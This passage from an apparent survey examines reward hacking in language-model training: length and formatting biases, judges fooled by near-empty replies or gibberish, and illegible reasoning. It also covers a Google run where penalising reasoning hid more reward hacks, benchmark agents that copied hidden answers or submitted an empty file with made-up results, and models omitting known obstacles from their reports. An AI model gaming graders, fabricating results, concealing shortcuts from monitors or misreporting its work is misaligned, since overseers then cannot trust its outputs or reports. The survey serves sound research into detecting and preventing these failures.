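Longer answers sometimes deserve a higher score. The extra words may supply a step or warning that a shorter answer omits, and a hard mathematics problem may need a long derivation. Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be a legitimate goal when it makes an answer more informative. A correlation between score and length therefore does not by itself establish a bias.

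One way to separate length from quality is to compare responses that are equally correct. In *Unlocking the Critic*, the average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of responses to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Much of this drop reflected real differences in correctness, since accuracy fell almost as much, from 0.92 to 0.14. But the score was also biased against longer responses, falling with length from 0.92 to 0.61 among correct responses and from 0.37 to 0.17 among wrong ones. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between score and length was −0.43.

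Singhal and colleagues' comparison of similar-length responses has the opposite weakness. If a policy improves an answer by adding a useful paragraph, the answer moves into a longer group, and the method attributes the gain to length. The 98% figure for WebGPT is the share of the reward gain that came with longer responses, and the extra text may not all have been padding.

A more direct test changes the length and keeps the content the same. In the finding on process reward models, for example, longer steps got higher scores although their logic was unchanged, so the extra score cannot be a reward for better reasoning.

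Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data by length before training the reward model. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 under standard PPO, and the simulated annotators preferred its answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the same approach shortened responses from 94 tokens to 82, and the annotators preferred the shorter responses 44% of the time. Much of the added length on Stack was apparently unnecessary, but the RLCD result does not support the same conclusion for dialogue.

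Longer reasoning has mixed effects too. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses contained more self-reflection than those of its base model, but the self-reflection did not necessarily make them more accurate. Lian and colleagues got better results on emotion recognition when their model answered without reasoning first. They suggest the reasoning examples used for training were too noisy.

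The evidence from content moderation is also unclear. Liu and colleagues added a reward for explanations within a target length and measured F1, a score that combines missed violations and false alarms. F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.54 for one model but stayed at 0.49 for another, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Longer explanations may therefore do little to make labels more accurate. They can still help a reviewer check a decision or a user appeal it, but a reward based only on the label doesn't account for either use.

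## Formatting, answer extraction and meaningless text that scores well

Length is only one of the surface features that can earn reward. Bold type and bullet points raise scores from many learned reward models, and a script that extracts an answer from between two tags ignores everything outside them. With enough optimisation, a policy can produce text that means nothing to a reader but still scores well.

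### Lists, bold type and emojis

Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, argue that formatting is easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning, so training tends to amplify it once the grader favours it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how strongly graders at the time favoured formatting. For each type of formatting, they took 200 responses that contained it, removed only that formatting, and had each grader compare the two versions. A grader unaffected by formatting would choose the formatted version half the time. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each grader chose it.

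| Grader | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90 | 76 | 87 | 87 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99 | 89 | 97 | 75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 51 | 55 | 27 |
| FsfairX | 96 | 69 | 15 | 65 |
| OffsetBias | 78 | 84 | 28 | 62 |

Nearly all of these graders favoured bold type, but they differed on emojis. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, had a weaker preference for bold type than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists.

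People seem to share some of these tastes. In about 50,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers, the answers people preferred contained more bold type, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and unlike people, it also favoured emojis and links. The human evidence is less direct because the answers also differed in content, and better models may use more formatting. Favouring lists can be reasonable, since they can make an answer easier to read, but it is a mistake to let formatting outweigh content. Zhang and colleagues found cases where bold type led GPT-4 to choose the worse answer.

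They then tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They removed the formatted examples from a set of comparisons, trained a reward model on the rest, and added a few pairs in which a formatted response beat an unformatted copy of itself. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold type rose from 57.5% to 88%, and its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. For lists, 0.14% raised it to 71.5%. The original set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% at most about 100.

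A likely reason so few pairs suffice is that the two responses in each added pair have the same words, so the reward model can lower its loss on them only by scoring the formatting. In ordinary comparisons, formatting varies along with everything else, so its effect is harder to learn.

These percentages count how often the formatted version scores higher, not by how much. Even a small difference can matter in training. If two equally good responses score 2.00 and 2.01 because one has bold type, GRPO's scaling gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as it would give a wrong and a right answer. The effect should be strongest when the responses in a group are otherwise alike, because larger score differences would outweigh the formatting.

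Policies trained on the biased reward models used more bold type and lists. Training on fresh responses from the current policy increased formatting more than training once on a fixed set. After one round on 20,000 prompts, a policy trained in rounds used about as much formatting as one trained once on 60,000, and later rounds added more. PPO also produced more formatting than training once. Even training with the reward model that had no added pairs increased formatting in a Llama model that already used a lot of it.

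Zhang and colleagues tried to remedy formatting bias by deleting every comparison that contained formatting from a set that included ordinary formatted responses. This removed 57% of the pairs, and the reward model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71% to 64%. Training the reward model to produce separate scores for quality and formatting worked better. Its preferences for bold type and lists fell to nearly 50%, and its accuracy on the difficult chat comparisons stayed at about 73%.

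*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons that AI judges give for their choices. In one example, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, declares both factually correct and picks the first for its "better structure". The human annotator also picked the first, but because the second contained historical errors. Among correct choices, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a critique that did not match the annotator's main arguments, though some of these judges may have had other good reasons.

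A policy trained against a judge that favours structure can improve the structure of its answers without fixing their errors. Training the judge only on its final choices does little to prevent this, because the critiques it writes are not scored. When there are only two choices, the judge can often pick the right one without a sound critique.

### A style reward that spread goblins

A reward for style can also favour particular words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces why several of the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

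The instructions for this personality called for playful language, which explained part of the difference. But the reward that OpenAI had used to train the personality also favoured one sign of playfulness, the mention of creatures. When OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", the reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

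OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. This fits the side effect of shared weights described earlier, except that the habit spread to other prompts instead of other parts of a response. Reusing model outputs as training examples could then reinforce the habit, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

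OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. The account of where the habit came from is well supported, but it describes no matched training run without the reward, so readers can't tell how much each step contributed.

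### Checks that read only a marked answer

Automatic checks avoid learned tastes by reading very little. For a mathematics problem, a typical check works as follows:

1. The prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a set place, such as inside a box.
2. A script searches the response for the box and copies its contents.
3. The script compares the contents with the reference answer. Some scripts use a mathematics library that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.
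4. The response scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

Everything outside the box disappears at the second step. In the notation used earlier, v(y) is just the contents of the box. If the right answer is 42, the scores are:

| Response | What the script compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation, 42 in the box | 42 | 1 |
| Derivation with two errors that cancel, 42 in the box | 42 | 1 |
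| No derivation, 42 in the box | 42 | 1 |
| 42 in the box, followed by a page of gibberish | 42 | 1 |
| Sound derivation, 42 in the last sentence, no box | Nothing | 0 |

Developers accept this narrowness because a scripted check, unlike a learned reward model, cannot be swayed by a confident tone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training with such checks on mathematics, code and logic, and says its developers avoided learned reward models there because these proved open to reward hacking in large-scale training.

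A reward that checks only the final answer also gives a lucky guess the same score as a derived answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which studies shortcuts on science benchmarks, points out that guessing an answer and then checking that it fits always scores better than giving up under this kind of reward. A guess among four equally likely options earns 0.25 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. The paper conjectures that training with such a reward teaches models to search for answers instead of deriving them.

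Many recipes add a format reward for writing the reasoning and the answer between separate pairs of tags. This reward may not depend on what the tags contain. *SATQuest* (2025) includes a function, adapted from Hugging Face's Open-R1, that gives 0.25 points for each of the four tags that appears exactly once, so four tags with nothing between them earn the full point.

Another function in *SATQuest* divides the length of the tagged passage by the length of the whole response. This one does penalise text after the answer, so 300 tagged characters followed by 100 of rambling score 0.75. But if the tagged passage grows to 900 characters, the same rambling lowers the score by only 0.1, so a policy could also raise its score by padding the reasoning. The four empty tags still score 1.

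*Logic-RL* (2025) trained models on logic puzzles and reports that, under its early format rules, they skipped the reasoning, put it inside the answer tags, guessed repeatedly, or went back to reasoning after they had answered. The researchers responded with stricter rules.

Such rules tend to block a particular shortcut and leave similar ones open. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) requires at least 100 characters of reasoning, which 100 characters of filler would satisfy. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) deducts 0.6 points for empty reasoning, but a single word might be enough to avoid the penalty. It also caps the format bonus at 0.75 so that a correct answer, worth 1 point, counts for more, but it deducts 0.3 points for missing tags. If the two parts of the reward are added together, a correct answer without tags scores at most 0.7, which is less than the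 0.75 for a wrong answer in perfect format.

### Right answers after the wrong marker

A capable model can score very poorly when the reward and the final test do not match. In a comparison of rewards, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on two sets of mathematics problems. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model had to write four hash signs before its answer. For MATH, which contains harder competition problems, it had to put the answer in a box. The table gives test scores in percent.

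| Reward used for mathematics | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0 | 19.8 |
| Skywork reward model based on Llama | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| Skywork reward model based on Qwen | 0.0 | 67.0 |
| Seed-X reward model | 0.0 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 92.0 | 56.2 |
| Automatic match with the correct number | 95.3 | 53.8 |

All three policies trained with ordinary reward models scored exactly 0 on GSM8K, the easier problem set, while improving on the harder problems. Feng and colleagues read the outputs and found that these policies had begun to put their answers in the box on both sets. GSM8K answers without the hash signs counted as wrong. The zeros are therefore almost no evidence about how well the policies do arithmetic.

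The reward models did not enforce the instruction about hash signs, and the test could not recognise a correct answer without them. The score of 95.3% probably also reflects formatting, since a model that reaches it after a short training run could most likely solve many of the problems at the start and mainly had to learn where to put the answer.

Feng and colleagues may overstate their case when they call this format hacking and describe the policies as exploiting the reward. The results suggest that the reward models did not penalize dropping the hash signs, but not that they gave boxed GSM8K answers higher scores. If both formats scored the same, the policies gained nothing by dropping the hash signs, and the boxed format may have spread from the MATH problems through the shared weights. Comparing scores for answers that differ only in the marker would help to settle this.

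An explicit check is not a complete safeguard either. When Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the same three reward models, its GSM8K score fell from 60.5% to between 1% and 16%. Training with the automatic match also lowered the score, to 42.4%.

### Meaningless text that policies found in training

In Hugging Face's summarisation experiments, a reward model failed on text unlike its training data. In two runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the policy learned to omit the spaces between words, producing strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". These runs achieved a higher total reward, but a GPT model chose their summaries over human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

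The KL penalty did not prevent this. The two policies had moved about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model, or roughly 1 to 1.6 nats per token for summaries of at most 53 tokens, compared with the 0.25 that OpenAI's 2019 experiments allowed for descriptive text. At β = 0.05, the penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points from their rewards, which was less than they gained in score.

Hugging Face calls this over-optimisation. It probably happened because the comparisons contained few if any summaries without spaces, so the reward model never learned to score them low. The reward model was also weak on ordinary text. At this size it agreed with human choices about 63% of the time, and with GPT-3.5's choices only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. The low preference rate therefore partly reflects a poor reward model, though few readers would call the summaries good. GPT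 preferred the summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy nearly 80% of the time.

AI judges can fail in a similar way even when they are given the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B compared each response with a reference answer. The policy collapsed into replies of fewer than 30 tokens that announced a solution and then stopped, and the judge kept marking them correct. A script that checked for a matching number would have given these replies 0, but developers often use AI judges because scripts cannot handle open-ended answers.

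A policy can also learn to produce nonsense when it grades itself. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the ratings as rewards. Across 60 runs, some policies ended up writing meaningless strings of hyphenated words, and at least one learned to state that its answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project. Because the policy and the grader were the same network, training changed both, so it is hard to tell whether the policy found text that the original model would have rated highly or the grader became more lenient.

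### Meaningless text that researchers searched for

After the collapsed run, Zhao and colleagues tested how widespread the weakness was. They gave a range of judges ten near-empty replies, such as a punctuation mark or a phrase that introduces a solution, in answer to five sets of questions, so the correct verdict was always "no". The table shows the percentage of replies that each judge accepted, on average and for the worst combination of reply and question set.

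| Judge | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

The judges' ordinary accuracy did not reveal this problem. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders on real answers more often than Qwen2.5-7B did, but it accepted about five times as many empty replies. Asking the judges to reason first and taking a majority vote did not reliably help. It lowered the 72B model's average to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's to 40.4%.

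Hiding the question helped more. When Qwen2.5-72B received only the reply and the reference answer, its error rate fell from 87.6% to 0 on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. With the question visible, the judge may have been checking whether the reference answered it and overlooking the reply. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and Zhao and colleagues warn that judges often need to see the question for such tasks.

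They also retrained a judge on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. The retrained judge accepted only 0.1% of the near-empty replies on average, and its agreement with human graders remained high. The test replies were not in its training data but were similar to it, so the result may not extend to other kinds of meaningless text.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty, to search for gibberish that scores well on a reward model ranked first on a standard benchmark. GPT-5's answers scored 17.5 on average. The two versions of the search produced gibberish that averaged 33.6 and 43.8, and that beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt in 97.6% and 100% of cases respectively. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4, so it takes optimisation to find gibberish that fools this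 reward model.

The search shows that meaningless text that scores well exists and that scores alone are enough to find it. It is much weaker evidence of how often normal training would produce such text, because the researchers designed the search to move away from ordinary language. The collapsed runs at Hugging Face and in Zhao and colleagues' experiment are better evidence of how often this happens, though they are only a few runs and do not give a rate.

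A KL penalty would heavily penalize most gibberish. If the reference model assigns a token a probability of 1/128,000, as a random choice from a 128,000-token vocabulary would, writing that token with certainty adds log 128,000, or about 11.8 nats, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.05, this subtracts 0.59 points per token. The best gibberish scored about 26 points more than the GPT-5 answers, so the penalty would cancel the advantage after about 45 such tokens, and the search allowed up to 2,048. But much of the gibberish consisted of repeated fragments, which would be penalized far less, because a language model usually assigns high probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times.

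## Reasoning and actions that earn no score of their own

Reasoning models and AI agents produce far more than their graders check. A model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a script checks one number, and a coding agent may run fifty commands before a test suite checks the resulting files. Under this outcome-only reward, every earlier step gets credit or blame based on a single result, so training reinforces whatever reasoning or actions tend to lead to a good result.

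The signal for any one step can be weak, and a small side effect can reverse it. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of its tasks, and checking its work once more would fix another 2%. If the check also makes 3% of runs hit the time limit, success falls to 94% and training discourages checking. Late and wrong answers both score 0, even though a user might much prefer a late one.

Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding only checkable answers encourages models to guess, fabricate reasoning or misuse tools. As with any unscored text before an answer, the reward encourages these shortcuts only when they produce the right answer more often than honest work does.

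### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero often switched between languages, mainly English and Chinese, while reasoning. Its reward covered only the correctness of the final answer and the tags around the reasoning, so mixing languages did not by itself lower the reward. To make its successor, DeepSeek-R1, easier to read, the developers first fine-tuned it on thousands of readable examples. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model still mixed languages during the reinforcement learning that followed, particularly when prompts were in several languages.

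The developers then added a language-consistency reward:

words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

The developers added the share of words in the target language to the reward for accuracy, so reasoning with 900 of its 1,000 words in that language earned an extra 0.9. The paper reports that this slightly reduced performance, which the developers accepted because people find the result more readable. In a later test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency declined steadily without the extra reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left accuracy on mathematics about the same and slightly lowered it on code.

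The small loss suggests that mixing languages may help a model reason, but it could also come from the way the two rewards combine. GRPO's scaling can magnify a trivial difference in score, as it can with bold type. When every response in a group is correct, a difference of a few foreign words may change the weights as much as a difference between right and wrong answers would, and some of those changes might harm accuracy.

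Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tested the benefit more directly by forcing a bilingual reasoning model to stay in one language on mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. They also traced the mixing to the stage of training with verifiable rewards. The drop in accuracy is evidence that switching helps, but it isn't conclusive, because blocking the word a model was about to write makes it write something it has had less practice writing, which could cause errors even if the other language had no advantage.

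### Reasoning that readers cannot follow

Reasoning can also become hard to follow even when it stays in one language. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found that most, though not the Claude models, produced some illegible reasoning before giving a readable final answer. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions.

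*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) describes a subtler form in OpenAI's o3. The model's reasoning used ordinary English words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage", but it was often unclear what they meant. A language-consistency reward would not discourage this, because every word is in English.

There are three main explanations for illegible reasoning:

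- **Drift.** If readable and unreadable reasoning lead to the same answers, random changes can accumulate, especially in recipes without a KL penalty.
- **Useful compression.** Odd words and fragments may carry information that the model uses, in less space than full sentences would take. Outcome-only reward would then favour them.
- **Leftover habit.** Some phrases may have helped earlier in training, or appeared by chance in successful responses, and stayed after they stopped being useful. Researchers sometimes call such text vestigial.

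Two of Jose's experiments give conflicting evidence about whether illegible reasoning is useful. When he made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped. But when he sampled many responses to the same question, the less legible ones were no more or less accurate than the others. If compression made reasoning better, one would expect them to be more accurate.

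The first result is weaker than it looks because illegible passages can contain a useful calculation among the nonsense, and deleting the passage deletes both. The edit also leaves the model with reasoning unlike anything it wrote in training, so suddenly removing even a meaningless habit might hurt its performance. The second result has a weakness too, since a model may write its strangest text when it is already struggling, which could hide any benefit of that text.

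Harder questions produce less legible text, which drift alone doesn't readily explain. One possible reason is that they need longer reasoning, and a model may have had little practice at keeping such long text coherent. Software faults and unsuitable sampling settings can also garble output, so a strange passage doesn't always come from training.

Retraining could separate these explanations better than editing does. If a few hundred further steps with a reward for legibility restored readable text without reducing accuracy, the illegible text was probably drift or habit. A lasting drop in accuracy would suggest compression. Repeating the original training with different random seeds would also help, because drift should produce different oddities in each run, whereas a useful shorthand might recur. The DeepSeek test resembles the first experiment, and the small, uneven drop it found is consistent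 with more than one cause.

### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

A developer might try to prevent bad reasoning by scoring it directly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which this happened by accident: a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes its main figures:

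- The frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%.
- The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of reward hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, the number that the model openly mentioned fell by only 10%, far less than the 61% in the first figure. For every 1,000 hacks at the start, the model mentioned 888 in its reasoning and left out 112. At the end there would be 1,260 hacks, of which it mentioned 801 and left out 459, about four times as many as before. Much of the 61% fall must then have come from something else, such as milder wording or fewer remarks about shortcuts that the model considered but did not take.

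In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on reasoning, rather than training in general, reduced them. However, the comparison involves only two runs, and the 26% rise is in features that accompany reward hacking, not in a direct count of it.

Such a penalty can change the wording of the reasoning more than the behaviour. Suppose a shortcut passes a test 90% of the time and honest work passes 60% of the time. A pass earns 1 point, and the penalty subtracts 0.5 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

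| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Works honestly, after mentioning the shortcut and rejecting it | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Before the penalty, mentioning the shortcut did not affect the reward. With the penalty, a model that takes the shortcut openly gains 0.5 points by dropping the mention and only 0.2 by dropping the shortcut. The penalty is also hardest on the last row, where the model did what its developers wanted. It would work better for a shortcut so complicated that the model had to plan it in writing, because the model could not then take the shortcut without mentioning it, as it does in the second row.

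Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This policy is generally sound when the reasoning is evidence of some other behaviour, since a model can stop producing the evidence and keep the behaviour. Penalising reasoning can therefore make it less useful for monitoring the model.

DeepSeek's language reward also scored reasoning, but in that case the developers wanted to change the text itself. A model can't earn a reward for English words by mixing languages in a less visible part of the same text. The reward still doesn't measure whether the English makes sense, so a policy could in principle earn it with fluent filler. The Google result is therefore a reason to be careful about what a score on reasoning measures, but it doesn't prove that every such score backfires.

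The effect may also vary in size between models. Cheng reports that Gemini models generally have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, as measured by a test called CoTControl. A model with less control might be less able to take a shortcut without writing about it.

### Shortcuts in an agent's actions

Actions give a model more opportunities for reward hacking than text does, because they can change the files a grader reads or the grader itself. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models used such opportunities when an honest solution was also available. The models worked in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) where they could run commands and Python code and read and write files. Their instructions named the task and did not mention monitoring or honesty.

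The tasks belong to four families: building a data pipeline, searching server logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing damaged files. Each family has six steps, set either separately or in chains where later steps need earlier results. A program outside the sandbox recomputes the right answer on hidden data. A second program searches the log of every command and file access for exploits, so a run can be marked both correct and dishonest.

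In one task, o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. It listed the folder, found a file of precomputed answers that the task description had not mentioned, and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never loaded the model file, and submitted an empty file with plausible made-up results. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission.

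A manual audit found no exploits in 50 runs that the second program had passed, and 3 false alarms among the 50 runs it had flagged. The table gives results for nine of the models, in percent. The hard tasks have the same loopholes as the standard ones but take more work to solve honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
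|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

A score based on solved tasks would barely separate Claude Opus 4.5, which never used an exploit on the standard tasks, from o3, which used one in about one case in eight. It would also rank DeepSeek-R1-Zero above DeepSeek-V3.

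V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data, but their rates are 0.6% and 13.9%. Thaman treats this gap as strong evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning goes with more reward hacking, though he calls the comparison observational. The developers trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without the fine-tuning on example answers that V3 received, and this difference could account for part of the gap. The benchmark also tests only finished models, so it can't establish which reward produced the behavior. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, but they differ in many other ways.

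The smallest figures are less reliable than the large gaps. Each model attempted ten instances of each task family, with six steps per instance, plus 35 chains in total. Even if all the chains came from one family, a single exploit in that family would give a rate above 1%, but the paper reports rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 in all four families. These rates don't fit the stated sample, although no plausible correction would close the gap with R1-Zero.

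Exploits stayed fairly rare in chains of up to four steps and rose sharply at five. Thaman attributes the rise to the fifth step being the first that the benchmark tests on hidden data, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work will pass. This fits the jump in all four families, but the jump could also come from chain length, because only the longer chains include a hidden test. Putting the hidden test at the second step would separate the two effects.

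Among the models whose reasoning was available, models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of exploit episodes. They usually cited efficiency, for example that a summary file would be faster to read than the logs, or that changing the number of iterations would be simpler than rewriting the program. One would expect this if training had rewarded results regardless of how models got them, though models could also have picked up the attitude from human programmers.

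Thaman then closed many of the loopholes by restricting file access, protecting the files used for grading, randomising intermediate outputs and verifying each step. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% across models and tasks, while the share of solved tasks barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Once o3 could no longer reach the hidden answers, it solved the log task honestly. So the models could often do the work without the exploits. The environment now offered fewer shortcuts, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the models became less likely to take one when it was available.

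### Obstacles left out of the final report

An agent often ends its work with a report to the user, and the report can be misleading even when none of the actions were. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers a test called Blocker Deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's summary that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of an obstacle.

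This finding does not identify a cause, and several reward setups could lead to the omissions. If a test suite scored only the files, the report would not affect the score, and the omissions could be an uncorrected side effect of other training. If a person or an AI judge read the report without seeing the work, admitting that a file was missing might lower the score, as a visible error message does for the software-installing assistant. A reward for short reports could also lead to omissions, even if it did not favor good news.

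A comparison of scores could help to tell these explanations apart, using two reports that differ only in whether they mention the obstacle. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The models can therefore report obstacles when told to, but this doesn't show which reward, if any, caused the omissions, because instructions could reduce them in any of these cases.

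## Reward designs that reduce blind spots

A developer who finds a blind spot can change what the grader reads, which features it counts, how strongly training optimises the score, or how often people revise the reward. If the grader never received information about a property, providing that information may help. If a surface feature raises the score without improving quality, the developer has to remove that cue, and if the grader ignores something important, the developer has to add a term to the reward. Limiting optimisation can help even when nobody has identified the fault, but it usually prevents some real improvement too.

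### Showing the grader more

The white lines in the robot experiment worked because they restored missing information. For text, the equivalent is to give the grader the whole response and any document it depends on. For an agent, it is to give the grader a log of the agent's commands and their results. In the earlier example, a failed software installation scored −1 if the assistant discarded the error message and −4 if it didn't. A grader with a log of which commands failed would give −4 either way, so the assistant would gain nothing by discarding the message. The log has to come from software that the agent cannot edit.

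The clearest gain so far is in the repaired story experiment, where accuracy rose by about 20 points. But the policy received the full story as well as the reward model, so much of the gain may have come from the policy's longer input.

A reward can still have blind spots when the grader has the right document. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained summarisation policies on a reward that checks whether a summary follows from its source. The summaries became too short, probably because a summary with fewer statements has fewer chances to contradict the source, and the reward gave no credit for completeness.

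A judge that reads more also costs more to run. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists input prices of $0.15 per million tokens for GPT-4o-mini and $3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a judge reads 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each of 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, it reads 1.6 billion tokens, which would cost $240 with GPT-4o-mini and $4,800 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about an hour to compare two such responses.

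Some raters in OpenAI's 2019 summarisation work were probably short of time and took a shortcut by checking only for copied text. AI judges make similar mistakes even when given the full text. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which a judge marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all disagreed. In 33% of these cases, the criterion required two things and the response contained only one. In 21%, the response was merely on the right topic, and in 18% the judge inferred a claim that the response never made.

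Showing the grader a model's reasoning carries another risk, because any score that depends on the reasoning also trains it. In Google's accidental run, this made shortcuts harder to see but no less common.

### Removing a known cue

When a reward model favours long answers, the developer can try to separate length from quality inside the reward model. *ODIN* (2024) does this by giving the reward model two outputs, or heads: a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. Training works as follows:

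1. Take a batch of human comparisons and compute both scores for every response.
2. Add the two scores together and apply the usual preference loss to the totals.
3. Add a length loss, |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length), where corr is the correlation across the batch. This pushes r_L to follow length and r_Q to ignore it.
4. Add a penalty for overlap between the weights of the two heads. Normalise those weights, so that the model can't satisfy the losses by setting the quality head to zero.
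5. Update the reward model and repeat. When training ends, discard r_L and use only r_Q as the reward for the policy.

On a test set of human comparisons, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. In comparisons between models with similar average lengths, eight college students also preferred the resulting policies' answers to answers from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

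ODIN removes less of the length bias than the correlation suggests. When people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN scored it higher only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% for the ordinary reward model but still worse than chance. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of test pairs, and ODIN scored it higher in 82.4% of those. Across all test pairs, ODIN therefore scored the longer answer higher about 73% of the time, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model.

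One possible explanation is that the length loss compares responses to many prompts, while the preference loss depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt. The quality head can therefore score the longer answer higher in each pair and still cancel the overall correlation with length, by giving lower scores to all the answers on prompts that tend to get long ones. Measuring the correlation within each prompt would test this.

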